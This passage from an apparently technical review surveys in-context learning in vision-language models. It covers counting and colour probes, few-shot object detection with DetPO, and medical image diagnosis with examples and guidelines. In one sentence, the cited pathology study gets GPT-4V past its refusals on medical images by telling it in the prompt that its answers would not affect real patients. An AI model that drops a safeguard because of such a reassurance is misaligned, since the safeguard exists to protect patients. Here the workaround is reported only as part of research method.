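The researchers matched each image token's vector to the words it most resembles inside the model. Some tokens in the peacock picture corresponded to "peacock" and others to "leg". With 16 demonstrations, the model gave less attention to the average "peacock" token and more to the average "leg" token when it answered. This happened in all four models they examined. Attention patterns alone don't establish a cause, but there is a more direct test, which involves no examples.

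They therefore prevented the answer from attending to the tokens that identified the animal or object, and compared this with blocking the same number of other tokens at random. These scores cover usual and altered images together:

| Model and task | No demonstrations | Random tokens blocked | Identifying tokens blocked | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B, counting | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% | 73.9% |
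| Qwen3-VL 32B, counting | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Gemma-4 31B, colour | 82.5% | 82.5% | 91.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |

Blocking the identifying tokens beat both the unmodified model and random blocking on all five tasks, for both models. This is the study's best evidence for selection, because blocking only removes information. If the model names the raven's colour correctly once it can no longer attend to the parts that identify the bird as a raven, it must already have had the colour information.

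The counting result is a little less certain, because a model that can't tell what animal it is looking at might spread its guesses over more numbers, which would help on altered animals. But that can't explain a colour score of 95%. Blocking also has little practical use as a fix, since someone has to specify the animal in advance, and it lowered Qwen3-VL's score on usual images by up to 4.7 points.

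Alzahrani and colleagues instead strengthened attention to the parts to be counted. Their average gain on altered pictures was only 3.3 points, even with the best settings for each model. Perhaps bias from recognising the animal causes more errors than a lack of attention to its legs.

### An old ability or a new one

If examples only help a model use abilities it already has, they should fail when those abilities are weak. The Princeton researchers tested this with 450 pictures of simple shapes, 50 for each number from 8 to 16. With these pictures, a model has no expectation about animals to override. Sixteen demonstrations did not make the counting reliable. Accuracy rose for some numbers and fell for others, including 10 and 15. Examples also helped less with altered animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer.

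For the peacock and the pink raven, the examples most likely got the models to use abilities they already had, since they could already count a few legs and name colours. Wang and Li had attributed failures with image examples to models inferring a task but not applying it to the new question. The larger models here evidently did apply it, though the task was familiar.

That doesn't settle whether a model can learn something new from a prompt, because none of the five main tasks required it to. A variant with plain shapes comes closer to testing this. The model had to count the "target shapes" in a picture, and only the examples showed that the targets were circles. Gemma-4 31B's score rose from 23.8% to 72.4%. It learned a rule it could not have known beforehand, but it still relied on old abilities to recognise and count circles.

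The larger models seem able to learn new rules of this kind, as they also did in the tests with made-up names. There is much less evidence that a handful of examples can improve perception itself. The Princeton researchers used only 16 examples for the harder counting test, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving on satellite images with hundreds, so a much longer prompt might do more.

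## Finding objects from instructions written for human annotators

Professional annotators usually label photographs using a written guide and a few labelled pictures. A guide for sorting waste might describe soft plastic as flexible and often see-through, and tell annotators to skip any piece smaller than a recognisable package. A multimodal model can take the same material in its prompt. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test whether this helps models find objects that rarely appear in pictures on the web.

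### A hundred unfamiliar detection tasks

The task is object detection, in which a model draws a box around every object of certain classes and names its class. The benchmark combines 100 datasets from Roboflow Universe, a site where people share labelled images. It has 564 classes and about 164,000 images, including X-rays, thermal images, aerial photographs, and pictures of factory defects and documents. Robicheaux and colleagues looked for datasets in which the class names alone would not be enough to identify the objects. Some names are scientific terms or acronyms, and others depend on context, such as "block" and "set" in volleyball.

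Each class comes with written instructions and about ten labelled objects for a model to learn from. Most of the experiments below use Roboflow20-VL, a subset of 20 datasets that the researchers chose for a competition in 2025.

The instructions imitate an annotator's guide, but specialists did not write them. GPT-4o drafted them from the class names, a description of each dataset and the example images, though it often overlooked the images and relied on the class names. People then checked the drafts and added missing visual details. Robicheaux and colleagues acknowledge that real guides, which annotators and their clients work out together, may be more nuanced. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of ordinary labelling guidance, but weak evidence of how much a radiologist's or engineer's own notes would help.

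### How detection is scored

A predicted box rarely matches the correct one exactly, so scoring starts from their overlap, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with a real object's box reaches a threshold, such as 50%.

Suppose the test images contain four pieces of soft plastic, and a model returns six boxes for that class, three of them correct. The boxes are ranked by confidence, highest first. Precision at any point in the ranking is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct. If the three correct boxes come first, precision is 100% at each of them. The piece the model misses counts as zero, so the average precision is (100 + 100 + 100 + 0) / 4, or 75%.

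If the three false alarms come first instead, precision is 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6 at the same three points. The usual method replaces each precision with the highest value at that point or later, which here is 50% all three times. The average precision is then (50 + 50 + 50 + 0) / 4, or 37.5%, which is half the earlier score for the same boxes in a different order.

Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of this figure over all classes and over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. Papers usually give it on a scale from 0 to 100. Since only the order of the boxes matters, a model can score well even if its confidence is always much too high. In *SAM 3*, which introduces a Meta model that outlines every object matching a short phrase, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) point out that this can make a high-scoring detector difficult to use. Someone still has to choose the confidence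 level above which a box counts as a detection.

### What each kind of guidance adds

Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *DetPO*, tested five unchanged models on the 20 datasets. They started with only the class names, then added the instructions, then the labelled example images. These are the mAP scores:

| Model | Class names | Names and instructions | Names, instructions and example images |
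|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 7.1 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 10.4 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 10.7 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

The instructions raised every model's score by 1.0 to 3.3 points. The example images then lowered the scores of all four Qwen models, two of them to well below their scores with class names alone. Only Gemini 3 Pro improved with the images, by 0.9 points.

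Instructions do not always help either. When Robicheaux and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same datasets, replacing the bare class names with instructions cut its score from 15.5 to 6.8. They suspect that such models learned detection from rigidly formatted requests, so anything extra in the prompt disrupts it. Gare and colleagues explain the harm from example images in the same way. This is plausible, since large Qwen models used examples well when counting legs, but neither group tested it directly.

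Technical limits may explain some of the harm. In Robicheaux and colleagues' experiments, very large requests with many images sometimes produced no valid response, and those images counted as zero. The researchers also had to limit Qwen to three example images and Gemini to 8,192 tokens of output per request. A low score with examples therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned nothing from them.

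### Turning the examples into text

Gare and colleagues' own method, Detection Prompt Optimization or DetPO, keeps the example images out of the final prompt. It uses them beforehand to improve the written description of each class. The same model normally finds the objects and revises the text, and its weights never change. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Draft a description.** The model receives the training images with every object of one class outlined in green, and describes what these objects have in common. It then compares the class with an example of each other class, outlined in red, and revises the description to exclude it.
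2. **Try it out.** The model uses the description to search the training images. A program checks the boxes against the correct labels and picks out the worst miss and the worst false alarm. A false alarm counts as worse if the model was confident or if the box covers an object of another class.
3. **Revise it.** The model compares the missed object with one it found correctly, and broadens the description to cover both. It then compares the false alarm with a correct detection and narrows the description to exclude the mistake.
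4. **Repeat.** If the new description lowers the score on the training images, the program goes back to the previous one.
5. **Choose a version.** The program tests five candidates, including the original instruction, on separate validation images and keeps the one with the highest mAP.

One of the datasets shows volleyball players. An early description of one action mentioned a black jersey, presumably because the players in the examples wore one. The model dropped that requirement after a missed player, and after a false alarm it added that the player must be "actively jumping". Serves and attacks were harder to separate, since both show a player in the air hitting the ball. The revised descriptions place a serve behind the service line and an attack at the net.

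Other changes were smaller. The original instruction for soft plastic described it as flexible, wrinkled and often transparent. The final version adds that it has no rigid structure and takes the shape of whatever it lies on.

With DetPO and a final re-scoring step, Qwen3-VL 30B rose from 11.9 to 21.6. Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 24 to just over 26. LLMDet, the best specialist detector in the comparison, scored 17.2, but it received only the class names, whereas DetPO had labelled examples of every class and more labelled images for validation. The result therefore shows only that a general model with labelled data can beat a specialist without any.

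DetPO also did better than GEPA, a general-purpose program for revising prompts, which raised Qwen3-VL 30B's score only to 13.0. GEPA gave feedback about errors as text, while DetPO showed the model its mistakes visually. With Gemini 3 Pro, though, GEPA reached 25.6, less than a point behind DetPO.

### How much of the gain comes from better text

The re-scoring step takes each box the model has predicted, draws it on the image and asks the model whether it contains an object of the class. The new confidence score is

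P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where each P is the probability the model gives to that answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Gemini does not reveal these probabilities, so Gare and colleagues used Qwen3-VL 30B to re-score Gemini's boxes.

Re-scoring only changes how the boxes are ranked and can't add or move any, but it raised Qwen3-VL 30B's score from 19.4 to 21.6, which is 2.2 of the 9.7 points the model gained. On a second benchmark, 50 rare classes from the LVIS dataset, the revised descriptions added 3.2 points and re-scoring added another 3.4.

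Re-scoring makes the model look at each object a second time, and the model seems to recognise some things better when it doesn't have to find them at the same time. In photographs of wild boar, Qwen3-VL 30B labelled almost all juveniles and piglets as adults when given the original prompt. After DetPO and re-scoring, it correctly identified 63% of the juveniles and 79% of the piglets. Its success with volleyball serves rose from 22% to 59%. However, re-scoring also gave low scores to some correct boxes, so the model missed more objects overall.

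Some of the other 7.5 points come from changes besides better descriptions. The original prompt did not ask for confidence scores, so Gare and colleagues gave every box a score of 1.0, which leaves the ranking of the boxes to chance. DetPO's prompt asks for a score with each box, allows at most 20 boxes, and covers one class at a time. The main comparison changes all of this along with the description.

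Several other results suggest that the wording accounts for a modest part of the gain:

- On the training images, repeated revision improved on the first draft by at most 2.8 points in any of the seven subject areas.
- With three labelled examples per class instead of ten, Qwen3-VL 30B still reached 18.9 before re-scoring, compared with 19.4.
- Showing the model random errors worked as well as showing it the worst ones.
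- When one shortened prompt covered all the classes at once, Qwen3-VL 30B fell from 19.4 to 16.0 and the 8B version from 15.3 to 12.5.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, measured the original instructions under the same conditions as the 12.5. With them, the model scored 11.3, so the DetPO text raised its score by 1.2 points. Shortening the descriptions may have removed useful detail, but this gain is still far below the almost ten points that Gare and colleagues report for the larger model.

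The method helped little on medical images. Qwen3-VL 30B scored 0.7 on them with the original instructions and 0.2 with DetPO and re-scoring, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 2.6 to 3.9. Gare and colleagues think the models were too weak on these images to begin with. This makes sense, because the method learns by comparing mistakes with correct detections, so it needs some correct detections to work.

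### What training on the same examples achieves

The labelled examples can also be used for training. *Your Model Already Knows* compared several ways of doing this on the 20 datasets:

| Method | Average mAP | Medical mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, class names | 10.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, instructions | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, DetPO text for all classes at once | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained prompt tokens | 14.2 | 0.0 |
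| Qwen3-VL 8B, LoRA fine-tuning | 14.2 | 0.7 |
| GroundingDINO, class names | 17.3 | 0.4 |
| GroundingDINO, fine-tuned | 35.7 | 35.3 |

The trained prompt tokens are one to three vectors that sit in the prompt like words but don't correspond to any. Training adjusts only these vectors, about 7,000 numbers on average, and leaves the model unchanged. They worked best between the image and the question, where they can use information from the image tokens and the question can use information from them. Across the nine datasets used to test position, this placement averaged 12.4, versus 9.6 for placing them before the image.

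LoRA matched that overall score by training 175 million parameters, but it damaged the model's other abilities. Accuracy on NaturalBench, a set of general questions about images, fell by 35% relative to the original model. The trained tokens and stored task vectors both avoid this damage.

The study concludes that general models already have much of what specialised fields require and only need the right prompt. Its scores only partly support this. The trained tokens raised a score of 10.8 by 3.4 points, while GroundingDINO, a specialist detector that takes class names as input, gained more than 18 points from the same examples.

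The medical results are the clearest case. The examples evidently contained enough for a detector to learn from, but neither prompting nor LoRA got the general model above 1. The study suggests that the model lacks the medical knowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GroundingDINO also scored close to zero before fine-tuning. Robicheaux and colleagues attribute the detector's improvement to its extensive earlier training in finding objects, which probably left it with only the new classes to learn. The size of its gain on the medical datasets is uncertain, because Gare and colleagues report 23.3 rather than 35.3 for a fine-tuned GroundingDINO on the same data.

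Class names seem to matter very little once a detector has been fine-tuned. *RF-DETR* (2025) reports that GroundingDINO did almost equally well on Roboflow100-VL when it was fine-tuned with numbers in place of the class names. A name such as "soft plastic" helps a model find the right objects when it has no labelled examples, but labelled boxes can provide that information without the name.

Better training methods have raised the scores further. The winning team in the 2025 competition scored 50.1 on the 20 datasets, and 42.8 on the medical ones, using a detector first trained on millions of other images. In *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026) raised the score of a version of GroundingDINO across all 100 datasets from 15.7 to 41.9 by training it in two stages, first with part of the network fixed and then with the whole network trainable.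 Robicheaux and colleagues report 55 to 59 for detectors trained on each dataset's full set of labelled images, so ten examples per class are now enough to reach most of that score.

For anyone who only needs bounding boxes, fine-tuning a detector is a better use of ten labelled examples than DetPO, and a general model could call that detector as a tool. DetPO is more useful when users can't change the model's weights, as with Gemini, or when the same model also has to answer questions about the image.

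### Learning rules from manuals and diagrams

Annotation instructions are mostly text, but much expert knowledge comes in pictures. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from illustrated manuals, diagrams, videos and labelled specimens. In some of its 102 tasks, the material explains the altered rules of a board game, and the model has to apply them to a new position. In others, the model gets an assembly manual and a photograph of a half-built object, and has to give the next step. In a third group, the model has to work out an unstated rule from labelled pictures and use it to classify a new leaf or crystal.

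A response passes only if it meets every requirement on a checklist. GPT-5.4 with extended thinking did best of the six models. It met 76.6% of the individual requirements but passed 26.5% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear how many tasks a careful person would pass.

To find out where the model went wrong, they took 24 tasks whose images they could describe fully in words, and gave GPT-5.4 different versions:

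| What the model received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The new image without the teaching material | 0 of 24 |
| The teaching material and the new image | 9 |
| The same, with the new image also described in text | 15 |
| The same, with the teaching material also put into text | 18 |
| Text only | 18 |

The zero is partly by design, because Chen and colleagues revised or dropped tasks that a model could solve without the teaching material. In the next rows, a description of the new image allowed the model to pass six more tasks, and a text version of the teaching material added only three. On these tasks, the model seems to have had more trouble reading the new image than learning the rule from pictures.

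That conclusion has some caveats. The text versions were tidier than the originals, so part of the improvement may come from clearer presentation. Most of the 24 tasks were also artificial and easy to put into words. The model still failed six of them without images, often because it lost track over a long series of steps.

Assembly manuals were the hardest material, with an average pass rate of 4.2%. In one task, GPT-5.4 found the right part of the manual and the right group of pieces, but confused the step the builder had just finished with the next one. In a set of such tasks, giving it the page number raised the share of requirements it met from 59.0% to 70.5%, but it still passed none of the tasks. Even with the right page, it had to match a half-built object to a drawing from another angle.

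## Medical images read with examples and clinical guidance in the prompt

Without retraining a model, a radiologist or pathologist can give it labelled images, a written guideline, or a correction when its answer seems uncertain. Which of these helps depends on why the model fails. General models scored close to zero at finding objects in medical images. They may misinterpret the task, their vision encoders may lose the relevant detail, or they may capture the detail but fail to link it to the right diagnosis.

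### Why models fail on unfamiliar images

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3, on 20 datasets. The best models recognised everyday objects very well, but the researchers describe every model's answers on medical images and pictures of molecules as nearly random, which is slightly too strong. Gemini scored 48.5% at spotting cancer in lymph node tissue, where guessing gives 50%, but 57.1% on skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, where guessing gives 14.3%.

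To test whether the models misunderstood the task, Zhang and colleagues wrote longer prompts that explained the field and described each category. Gemini's average score rose by only 1.4 points. GPT-4's fell by 22.8 points, but on one question with two possible answers it scored 2.3%, far below what guessing would give, so it must usually have given no usable answer. Gemini and Qwen2-VL scored at least 9 out of 10 on a quiz about the prompts, which suggests they understood the text.

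Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors from CLIP to check whether the vision encoder captures the relevant detail, as Vo and colleagues did with the five-legged animals. The classifier reached 84% on the skin lesions and 83% on CT scans of possible COVID patients, and the encoders of open-weight models did about as well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a "mapping deficiency", meaning the models have not learned which visual features go with which labels.

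The gap between the classifier and the complete models is probably smaller than it looks. On one set of chest X-rays, the classifier scored 74% and GPT-4 about 6%. But the best published system for the full task scores only 29.4%, so the classifier almost certainly had an easier version of the task. On a simplified version the researchers used later, GPT-4 scored 63.4% without demonstrations. The researchers also had no access to the encoders of GPT-4 and Gemini, the two models they went on to test with demonstrations.

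Those tests are better evidence, because demonstrations can supply a missing link between features and labels but not missing visual detail.

| Images | GPT-4, no demonstrations | GPT-4, eight | Gemini 1.5, no demonstrations | Gemini 1.5, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (XCOVFour) | 45.3% | 84.3% | 74.2% | 79.8% |
| Chest X-rays (NIH-Chest) | 63.4% | 73.6% | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| CT scans (CT-XCOV) | 50.0% | 59.1% | 54.3% | 81.3% |
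| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 54.4% | 64.0% | 53.3% | 75.6% |
| Lymph node tissue (Camelyon17) | 50.0% | 45.2% | 53.2% | 50.4% |

The X-ray, CT and skin results fit the explanation well, but the lymph node tissue results do not. On molecules, the demonstrations helped little or not at all, and Jiang and colleagues found the same with up to about 2,000 examples.

### When the examples don't match the patients

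A hospital's labelled examples may differ from the images it later wants to classify. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly when the demonstrations came from a different source, such as another part of the dataset with its own image style. The proportions of the labels in the demonstrations mattered more. On the CT scans, Gemini scored 79.0% when the eight demonstrations were evenly split between the two categories and 65.9% when the split was two to six. However, GPT-4 did slightly better with an uneven split on one set of X-rays.

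Demonstrations can also teach a model misleading associations. If every melanoma in them comes from one clinic's camera and every harmless mole from another's, the model could learn to recognise the camera, and would then be wrong about patients for whom the pairing is reversed. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of reversal. On coloured handwritten digits, two misleading demonstrations cut GPT-4's accuracy from 89.6% to 49.0%, and eight cut it to 80.3%. On skin lesions, eight misleading demonstrations raised GPT-4's score by two points and Gemini's by six, compared with 10 and 22 points from ordinary ones. The two experiments used different test images, so the comparison is rough.

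### Cancer tissue and well-chosen examples

The most encouraging early result came from *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4V small images of stained tissue from three public datasets: PatchCamelyon (lymph nodes with or without breast cancer), MHIST (two types of colon polyp) and CRC100K (eight types of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer). GPT-4V often refused to interpret medical images, so they stated in the prompt that its answers would not affect real patients.

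Ferber and colleagues chose the example images at random or by similarity to the new image. To find similar images, they used Phikon, a vision encoder trained on images of cancer tissue, and took the same number of closest matches from each category. The model therefore could not classify the new image by picking the most common label among the examples.

| Demonstrations | PatchCamelyon | MHIST |
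|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Ten per category, random | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| Ten per category, similar | 88.3% | 83.4% |

The examples made GPT-4V better at telling tumours from healthy tissue, not just less inclined to diagnose cancer. Without them, it identified every tumour in PatchCamelyon but also labelled 80% of the healthy tissue as cancerous. With ten similar examples per category, it still found nearly all the tumours and classified 80% of the healthy tissue correctly.

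The paper's claim that GPT-4V matched or beat specialist networks depends on which networks it is compared with. Ferber and colleagues trained four ordinary image classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers, on the same few examples that GPT-4V received for each test image. GPT-4V beat the best of them by 6.6 points on PatchCamelyon and 3.3 on MHIST. Each dataset had only 60 test images, so those leads amount to four images and two images respectively. A classifier that used Phikon's vectors and the full set of labelled images scored about 93% on MHIST, ten points above GPT-4V. Anyone with Phikon and those labels could therefore have got more accurate answers without GPT-4V, though not its written explanations. On CRC100K, the Phikon classifier led by 61.7 points when GPT-4V received no examples and by 18.3 when it received five per category.

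GPT-4V's MHIST scores are also somewhat inflated because Ferber and colleagues tested only polyps on which all the pathologists had agreed. *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis* (2025) cites a similar result by Ono and colleagues, in which 20 examples raised GPT-4V's score on brain tissue from about 40% to about 90%. It points out that images in such datasets are unusually uniform, with the same staining, size and resolution. Slides from several hospitals would be a harder test.

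Zhang and colleagues found no benefit for GPT-4 on lymph node tissue, but they used eight examples in total and did not select them by similarity. Ferber and colleagues used 20 examples, and their selection method accounted for about 13 of the 28 points that GPT-4V gained on PatchCamelyon.

### Newer models and harder questions

Sorting tissue into two categories is much simpler than most clinical questions. For *SMMILE* (Rieff, Varma and colleagues, 2025), nine doctors and two medical students wrote 111 problems, each with demonstrations chosen to teach the task. A language model graded the answers to open-ended questions. Across 15 models, the demonstrations raised accuracy on these questions by an average of eight points. GPT-4o improved from 32.6% to 49.9%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by a point, and that of LLaVA-Med, a model trained for medicine, fell from 21.7% to 10.2%.

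Seven of the 15 models did worse than the 27.9% accuracy expected from picking one of the demonstrations' answers at random. The models were also sensitive to details that would not trouble a doctor. One irrelevant example lowered performance by up to 9.5%, and putting the most relevant example last improved it by up to 71%.

Rieff and colleagues had both a language model and clinicians grade the answers. When the two largest Qwen2.5-VL models were given demonstrations, the grading model accepted 42% to 43% of their answers, while the clinicians accepted 31% to 33%. Rieff and colleagues suspect that the grading model was too lenient towards answers that copied the wording of the demonstrations.

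Counting and locating cells is harder still. In *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy*, Ganguly, Biswas and colleagues (2025) collected 252 microscope images with 11 types of cell and gave models one, three or six demonstrations. They scored the models by F1, averaged over overlap thresholds from 5% to 70%, which is much less strict than the mAP used for Roboflow100-VL.

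| Model | One demonstration | Three | Six | Six, with cells already located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

In most rows, demonstrations barely change the detection score, although Ganguly and colleagues conclude that they consistently improve it. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned on, which scored 0.06 with no demonstrations. For the last column, a separate model called SAM first outlined the objects, and the language model only had to name the cell in each crop. This helped most models far more than extra demonstrations did, so their main difficulty was finding the cells. The best score with SAM was still only 0.30.

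Later models start with better medical knowledge. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5, with no examples in the prompt, was moderately accurate on brain tumours and tissue slides and had improved considerably on mammograms, but was not ready for independent clinical use. Researchers are still working on how to choose examples. *MedICL* (2026) selects them by type of scan, part of the body and type of question, then checks that the model can answer each one before using it in the prompt.

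### A reporting guideline without the findings

Written guidance is easier to obtain than labelled images, and radiologists already have plenty of it. BI-RADS, the standard system for breast imaging, defines terms such as "spiculated margins" (a mass with spikes radiating from its edge) and links combinations of findings to a level of suspicion. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) put a condensed version of BI-RADS in a model's prompt.

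The researchers wanted the model to write reports for training another system. Given only the image, it produced fluent reports that were often inaccurate or inconsistent. Adding the guideline improved the structure and style but left factual errors. The researchers therefore added the true findings for each image, taken from human annotations, and had a radiologist check the reports. They do not give error rates for the three versions, so the size of each improvement is unknown.

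A separate experiment does have numbers. Harmanani and colleagues gave models a breast image and the guideline and asked for a diagnosis. A radiologist also scored the reasoning in 20 cases, including whether the model interpreted each finding correctly and chose a BI-RADS category that followed from the findings. These are the results for ultrasound:

| Reader | Cancers identified | Benign cases identified | Correct interpretation of findings | Correct BI-RADS category |
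|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| MedGemma 4B | 35% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Radiologist | 93.9% | 75.8% | – | – |

The two models applied the guideline almost perfectly but still missed about two thirds of the cancers. The guideline explains what spiculated (spiked) margins mean, but the model still has to detect them in the image. If it mistakes them for smooth margins, it can reason correctly from that error to a benign diagnosis.

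A text-only reasoning model identified 82.5% of the cancers when it received findings from a trained vision model but no guideline. The experiments used different language models, but the size of the difference suggests that accurate findings mattered much more than guidelines for these systems.

### Asking a clinician about uncertain answers

A clinician can supply those findings, though not for every image. In *Uncertainty-Driven Expert Control*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose Expert-CFG, a method that requests a clinician's help only with the 5% of answers the model is least certain about. They had already fine-tuned the model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, on medical questions, but its weights stay fixed while the clinician helps.

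They measure uncertainty with entropy. For each token in the answer, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible token and the sum runs over all of them. If the model is torn equally between "left" and "right", H is 0.69. If it gives "left" a probability of 95%, H is 0.20. The average over the answer's tokens is the uncertainty score.

For an uncertain answer, the system retrieves related text, and the clinician highlights or corrects the important words. The model then computes the next token's probability twice, once with the highlighted words and once with them almost suppressed, and combines the results:

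log P(new) = γ log P(with) − (γ − 1) log P(without).

A γ above 1 exaggerates the effect of the highlighted words. Suppose the model is asked whether an MRI scan is T1 or T2, and the clinician highlights "T1". If the highlighting raises the probability of "T1" from 30% to 60%, a γ of 1.5 raises it to about 74% after rescaling. The method also increases the model's attention to the highlighted words.

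| Help with the 5% most uncertain answers | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 85.2% | 65.2% |
| Retrieved text | 82.0% | 85.3% | 66.0% |
| Expert's text in the prompt | 83.4% | 86.1% | 67.3% |
| Expert-CFG | 84.7% | 87.8% | 69.6% |

However, the expert guidance was mostly simulated. For open-ended questions, Liang and colleagues used the correct answer as the expert's note. For yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 usually extracted key terms from retrieved text. The gains therefore show mainly that the model can repeat an answer it is given, and a real clinician could have corrected the same 5% of answers directly.

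The uncertainty score may be more useful. On all three datasets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one more than 80% of the time. But the model made some errors with high confidence, and the clinician would never receive those. On SLAKE, 42% of the confident errors involved position, such as confusing left and right. This mistake could be serious, and it is easy to make because an X-ray or scan often shows the patient's left side on the right of the image.

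### Correct answers without an image

A model that answers medical questions more accurately when given examples or guidance may not be seeing the images any better. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons for this doubt. The researchers asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to describe images that were not attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked about a non-existent brain scan, Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke in the left half of the brain. If an upload failed in a hospital, the user might receive a detailed diagnosis that was not based on any image.

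The researchers then ran six standard benchmarks without the images. Four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. That figure needs some care, because it makes no allowance for guessing. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions would keep more than 60% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. The results for two medical benchmarks with five options per question, where guessing gives about 20%, are easier to interpret:

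| Model | MicroVQA, with images | Without | MedXpertQA, with images | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 77.8% | 37.9% |

Without the images, all three models still did much better than chance, so the questions must contain useful clues. Asadi and colleagues state that every model's score without images was larger than the accuracy it gained from them. By these figures, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA. The images clearly improve accuracy, but by much less than the headline scores suggest.

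In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small text-only version of Qwen2.5, which can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than ten percent on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written. Training on specialist data can therefore raise a model's score above that of specialists without improving its ability to read images.

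Models may behave this way partly because ordinary training does little to discourage it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model can do almost as well in training by ignoring the image, and that training data never include examples with missing or mismatched images. Images also help much more in some subjects than in others, adding between 1.2 and 77.3 points to accuracy across ten fields.

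Reading the model's explanation doesn't solve the problem. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the image, so it compares the model's answers with and without the image.

### A fair test of examples and guidance

The same comparison can test clinical guidance if researchers ask every question with and without the guidance, and with and without the image. Suppose a guideline raises accuracy from 60% to 70% with images and from 45% to 55% without them. The images add 15 points in both cases, so the guideline probably helped the model use clues in the text. If accuracy without images rose only from 45% to 46%, the images' contribution would grow from 15 points to 24, and most of the guideline's 10-point gain would depend on the images.

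A prompt that tests how much a model can do without the image should not mention that the image is missing, because mentioning it will lead to an underestimate. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried.

Swapping in another patient's image is a useful second control, since a model may refuse to answer when the image is missing. The new image should suit the same question but have a different correct answer. A model that relies on the image should change its answer to match. If it keeps giving the first patient's diagnosis, it is probably answering from the text.

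The classification tests by Zhang, Ferber and their colleagues need these controls less because they used the same question for every image and balanced the categories, so the question contained no clue to the answer. But Ferber and colleagues got their best scores with examples that Phikon selected based on the test image, and the selection itself might hint at the answer. For example, if the selected cancer images all look alike and the healthy ones vary, the test image is probably cancerous. To check for this, researchers could keep the selected examples and swap only the test image. Blank example images and shuffled labels, the controls in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, would also show whether the model learned from the examples' content.

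Even a gain that depends on the image could come from better interpretation of details the model already detected. To test perception, researchers need to ask the model about the findings, such as whether a mass has spiculated margins, and score the diagnosis separately.

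## Building specialist vision models into a multimodal model

When language models had to find cells in microscope images, a separate model that outlined the cells helped most of them far more than extra examples did. Developers can also build specialist models into a multimodal model and train it to use their output. *Incorporating Visual Experts to Resolve the Information Loss* (He, Wei and colleagues, first posted January 2024, final version 2025) describes IVE, a Huawei system that does this in two ways.

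### What captions leave out

A CLIP-style encoder learns to match pictures with short captions. He et al. give the example of a photograph captioned "Two big white dogs tied to a pole next to a cycle". The picture also contains a car and a building, but an encoder that discarded both could still match it with its caption. They call this information loss. Longer captions help only partly, because even the detailed descriptions used to train LLaVA leave out objects such as paintings and pots.

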